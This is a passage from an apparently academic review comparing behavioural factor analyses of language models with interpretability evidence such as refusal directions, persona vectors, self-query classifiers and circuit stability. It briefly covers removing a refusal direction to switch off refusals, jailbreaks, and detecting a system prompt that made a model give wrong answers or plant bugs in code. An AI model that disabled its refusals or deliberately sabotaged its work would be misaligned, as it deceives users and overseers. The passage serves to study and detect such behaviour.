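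The evidence for the factor is weaker than it looks from the ratio alone. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the researchers' threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline. The 61 configurations also come from only 16 language models, most of which appear several times with different sampling settings. Sixteen configurations are versions of Grok, which gave unsafe responses up to 28.1% of the time, while no configuration from another company exceeded 11.8%. Much of the factor could therefore be a difference between Grok and the other models, and repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much.

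Even a secure factor wouldn't imply a shared mechanism. The table gives made-up refusal rates for four language models under two internal arrangements.

| Language model | One shared direction (weapons, fraud) | Two separate directions (weapons, fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| B | 90%, 30% | 70%, 70% |
| C | 30%, 90% | 50%, 50% |
| D | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

In the middle column, every language model refuses through one direction, but separate parts of the network detect weapons and fraud and feed into it. Those parts vary independently of each other across models, so the two refusal rates have a correlation of zero. In the right-hand column, each model has a separate direction for each kind of harm, but developers who worked harder on one also worked harder on the other, so the correlation is 1. Factor analysis would therefore find a common factor only in the right-hand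 column, even though the models there have two refusal directions rather than one.

In both cases, an intervention would correctly show whether refusals share a direction. Removing a shared direction would stop all refusals, while removing a separate weapons direction would leave refusals of fraud unchanged.

Some of the MultiJail results would fit a mixed arrangement, with many ways of recognising harm and one way of refusing. The researchers fitted an item response model with terms for language:

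$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the overall safety of language model $j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment in language $L$. Prompt $i$ has discrimination $\alpha_i$ and difficulty $\beta_i$ in English, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. High values of $\tau$ were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Severe mistranslations explain some of the largest values, but translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variance in $\tau$. If a single direction in the network mediates refusal, this extra difficulty could arise earlier, where the network identifies the topic of the request. Responses alone can't show whether that happens, and the researchers couldn't check the internals because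 the models were closed.

The evidence for the direction also has limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in a paper on causal claims that is also called *Position*, use refusal to explain what different kinds of evidence support. A probe that predicts refusal shows that the information is present at a layer, but that layer may not produce refusal, because an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the response. If changing the activations changes refusal, the intervention has a causal effect under the tested conditions. There may still be other mechanisms, and the same change may not work on an unfamiliar jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusal).

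Removing one direction can switch off refusal even if refusal depends on several things, because it may need all of them. Later work cited in the MultiJail study found weaker secondary directions (Pan and colleagues, 2025; Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026). The study suggests that these could account for the remaining differences between kinds of harm.

A more direct test would be to intervene on a model and check whether its benchmark scores change in line with a factor's loadings. Refusal strictness is the factor found in the eight safety benchmarks. If the refusal direction accounts for it, adding that direction to an open language model should raise the model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard and leave its TruthfulQA score roughly unchanged.

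Success would show that the direction can produce the factor's pattern within one language model. To explain why models differ in strictness, researchers would also have to measure the direction in many of them. Raw measurements wouldn't be comparable, because each model represents information differently. Researchers could instead measure how many standard deviations separate harmful from harmless requests along each model's own direction.

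### Trait factors and activation shifts

In 2025 researchers identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, and called them persona vectors. If behavioural factors reflect how a model organises traits internally, traits that load together should have similar directions, and opposed traits should have opposite ones.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports a closely related test based on how training shifts activations. Hunter, Wen and colleagues compared 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained to show one trait. For each version, they averaged the change in activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. They compared these average shifts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

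All 276 cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. One reason is that every version moved partly in the same direction whatever its target trait. This common shift made up about 52% of the length of each change, so it alone would produce cosines of about 0.52² = 0.27 if the remaining parts were unrelated. But the shift was too small to make truly opposite traits look similar. If the remaining parts were exactly opposite, the cosine would be 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, far below the lowest observed value.

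After removing the common shift, they also found that pairs of traits with opposite behavioural loadings, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. Of six behavioural factors, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Grouping the 24 shifts by similarity gave five clusters that only partly matched the behavioural factors. The results were consistent at two other layers.

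The common shift could cause drift in behaviour, but the paper doesn't establish this, because the evidence for drift comes mainly from the later experiments, which used other language models.

One possible reason the other five factors were not found is that they come from an earlier dataset and are not the three factors that later appeared in all three language models. Another is that the neutral prompts may have given the traits little chance to appear, whereas the behavioural scores came from questions designed to bring them out.

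A further problem is that similar activations can produce opposite behaviour. To a first approximation, the effect of training on trait $A$ on behaviour $B$ is

$$\Delta B \approx g_B \cdot d_A$$

where $d_A$ is the shift in activations and $g_B$ describes how sensitive the behaviour is to each part of them. Suppose that two kinds of training produce the shifts $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their cosine is 0.8, but if $B$ depends only on the second number, one raises it and the other lowers it by the same amount. Removing the shift common to all 24 versions wouldn't fix this if some of them also shared large changes that have no effect on the behaviour.

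Researchers could avoid the problem by adding each shift to the original language model and measuring all 24 traits. If the side effects matched those of training, the shifts would account for the behavioural pattern even if their cosines did not resemble it.

In the same paper, Claude Opus 5.5 had to predict side effects from this geometry, assuming that traits are directions and that each trait affects others in proportion to how closely their directions align. Its forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.21 to 0.35 across all the theories it tried. Claude had no access to activations, so the result tests its guesses about the directions more than whether such directions exist.

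### Predicting from outside and from inside

Another way to compare responses with internals is to test how well each predicts a model's behaviour. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) tried to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. After each answer, they asked the model roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct, and recorded the probability of a "yes" to each. They gave these probabilities to a linear classifier, along with measures of confidence and the probabilities of the possible answers.

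In Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, follow-up questions often predicted correct answers as well as, or better than, a linear classifier that used the hidden state at the last position.

The internals still contain at least as much information as the responses, because the network computes every response from its activations. A good enough predictor with access to all of them could therefore do at least as well. But a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a classifier with limited training data can mistake chance patterns in them for real ones. This is less likely with only fifty probabilities. Each follow-up question also makes the network do further computation on its answer, which a single hidden state can't reflect.

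The method doesn't depend on accurate self-knowledge either. Sam and colleagues found that unrelated pieces of text sometimes worked better than the questions. The probabilities are useful because they vary with the state of the language model, whatever the question appears to ask. Similarly, questionnaire signatures help to identify a language model without measuring its personality.

The same approach could detect a system prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to give wrong answers (95% accuracy) or to put bugs in its code (100%). But the classifiers had learned from labelled examples of altered and unaltered behaviour, so they could not have been trained this way to find a hidden tendency that nobody had already identified.

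Other researchers have tried to use a language model's internals to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues (2025) that looks for signs of generalisation in internal circuitry. The paper proposes a competition on the same question for difficult mathematics. Contestants receive a problem that a language model has solved, and must decide whether the model would also solve variants of it, such as a triangle problem with different side lengths.

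The organisers tried two simple methods, meant only as starting points for contestants, on one language model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the last position of the problem was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on signs of confidence during the written reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points).

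Štefánik and colleagues state as an assumption that behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to predict success on the variants. They don't report testing follow-up questions like those used by Sam and colleagues. The correct labels also come from behaviour, because the organisers run the language model on the variants to determine whether a solution is robust. When variants are easy to generate, running the model on them is the obvious choice. Internal methods would be more valuable where that is impossible, for example if the inputs that matter are rare or nobody knows what they look like.

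### Whether claims about beliefs need behaviour

Friedman and Duede question a common way of looking for beliefs inside language models. Researchers list the features a belief should have, such as being accurate, fitting with other beliefs and guiding action, then look for an internal state that has them. In practice, they often train a probe to separate true statements from false ones.

The search for a "truth direction" has gone much like the search for a refusal direction. One early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Later researchers addressed many such failures, and some now describe two directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative.

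A probe may also pick up something that coincides with truth in its training examples, such as what experts widely believe. The refusal direction is similarly ambiguous, because it could represent harm, the developer's disapproval or the decision to refuse. To distinguish these, researchers would need requests that involve some of them but not others, such as a harmful request that developers have never taught language models to refuse.

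Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and can fit with a person's other commitments, so a probe could easily fail to distinguish them. They differ when circumstances change, because acceptance depends on what is at stake while belief responds to evidence. A researcher would tell which state a language model has by varying the stakes and the evidence separately and observing its behaviour.

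Varying the stakes could also improve latent-variable studies. Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from 16 outputs about each case. If they repeated the questions with the same evidence but higher stakes, a belief should stay the same, although the best decision might change. A shift in the inferred value would suggest that it reflected acceptance rather than belief.

Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to argue that researchers should study behaviour first. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another, and scientists first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have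 missed. On this view, internal methods remain useful, but researchers need to study behaviour in many settings before they know what to look for.

Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is most needed for what behaviour can't establish: finding intentions that a language model's outputs conceal, showing that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. The non-identifiability result supports part of this case, since two language models can respond identically throughout a test and differ elsewhere.

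However, their survey describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete, which makes it hard to show that something is absent from a model. If researchers find and disable one pathway that retrieves a dangerous fact, the network may have another. In some networks, when researchers remove a component, other parts take over its work. Barez and his co-authors accept that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, and call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

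The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Friedman and Duede mostly ask what justifies calling an internal state a belief, and behaviour in varied settings is good evidence for calling it one. Barez and colleagues worry about failures that may not appear in any setting tried so far. A researcher could use behaviour to decide what a direction represents, then monitor that direction while the model is in use.

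### How stable internal findings are

Anyone who compares a factor with a circuit needs to know whether repeating the analysis would find the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used three simple tasks, including choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

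The overlap between two circuits is measured here as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with ten connections each, seven of them shared, have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. Repeating the search on new samples from the same set of prompts gave an average overlap of 0.56. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. The faster approximations that researchers use on larger networks added noise, often raising the standard deviation above the average. A small change in the sample can then change which connections are included in the circuit.

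The analyst's settings mattered even more in some cases. On a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, one method's circuit had an overlap of 0.071 with the most typical circuit. The circuits had nine and six connections and shared just one. In circuits this small, a single connection changes the overlap a lot. They also explained the behaviour badly, since most circuits for this task gave a different answer from the full network on 69% of prompts. The low overlap is therefore better evidence that these circuits were poor than that the network has no stable mechanism. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with several equally good explanations but doesn't prove that there are any.

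Internal features can also look meaningful when they are not. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic descriptions of features scored well even when the structure was random, much as coin tosses can fit a Rasch model. They recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they want to estimate, which interventions would reveal it, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. Latent-variable analysts face similar choices about how many factors to use and how to rotate them.

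Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 new samples of the prompts. A behavioural factor needs a comparable check, such as leaving out one family of language models at a time. If either the factor or the circuit fails its check, a mismatch between them is weak evidence about whether the factor corresponds to anything inside the network.
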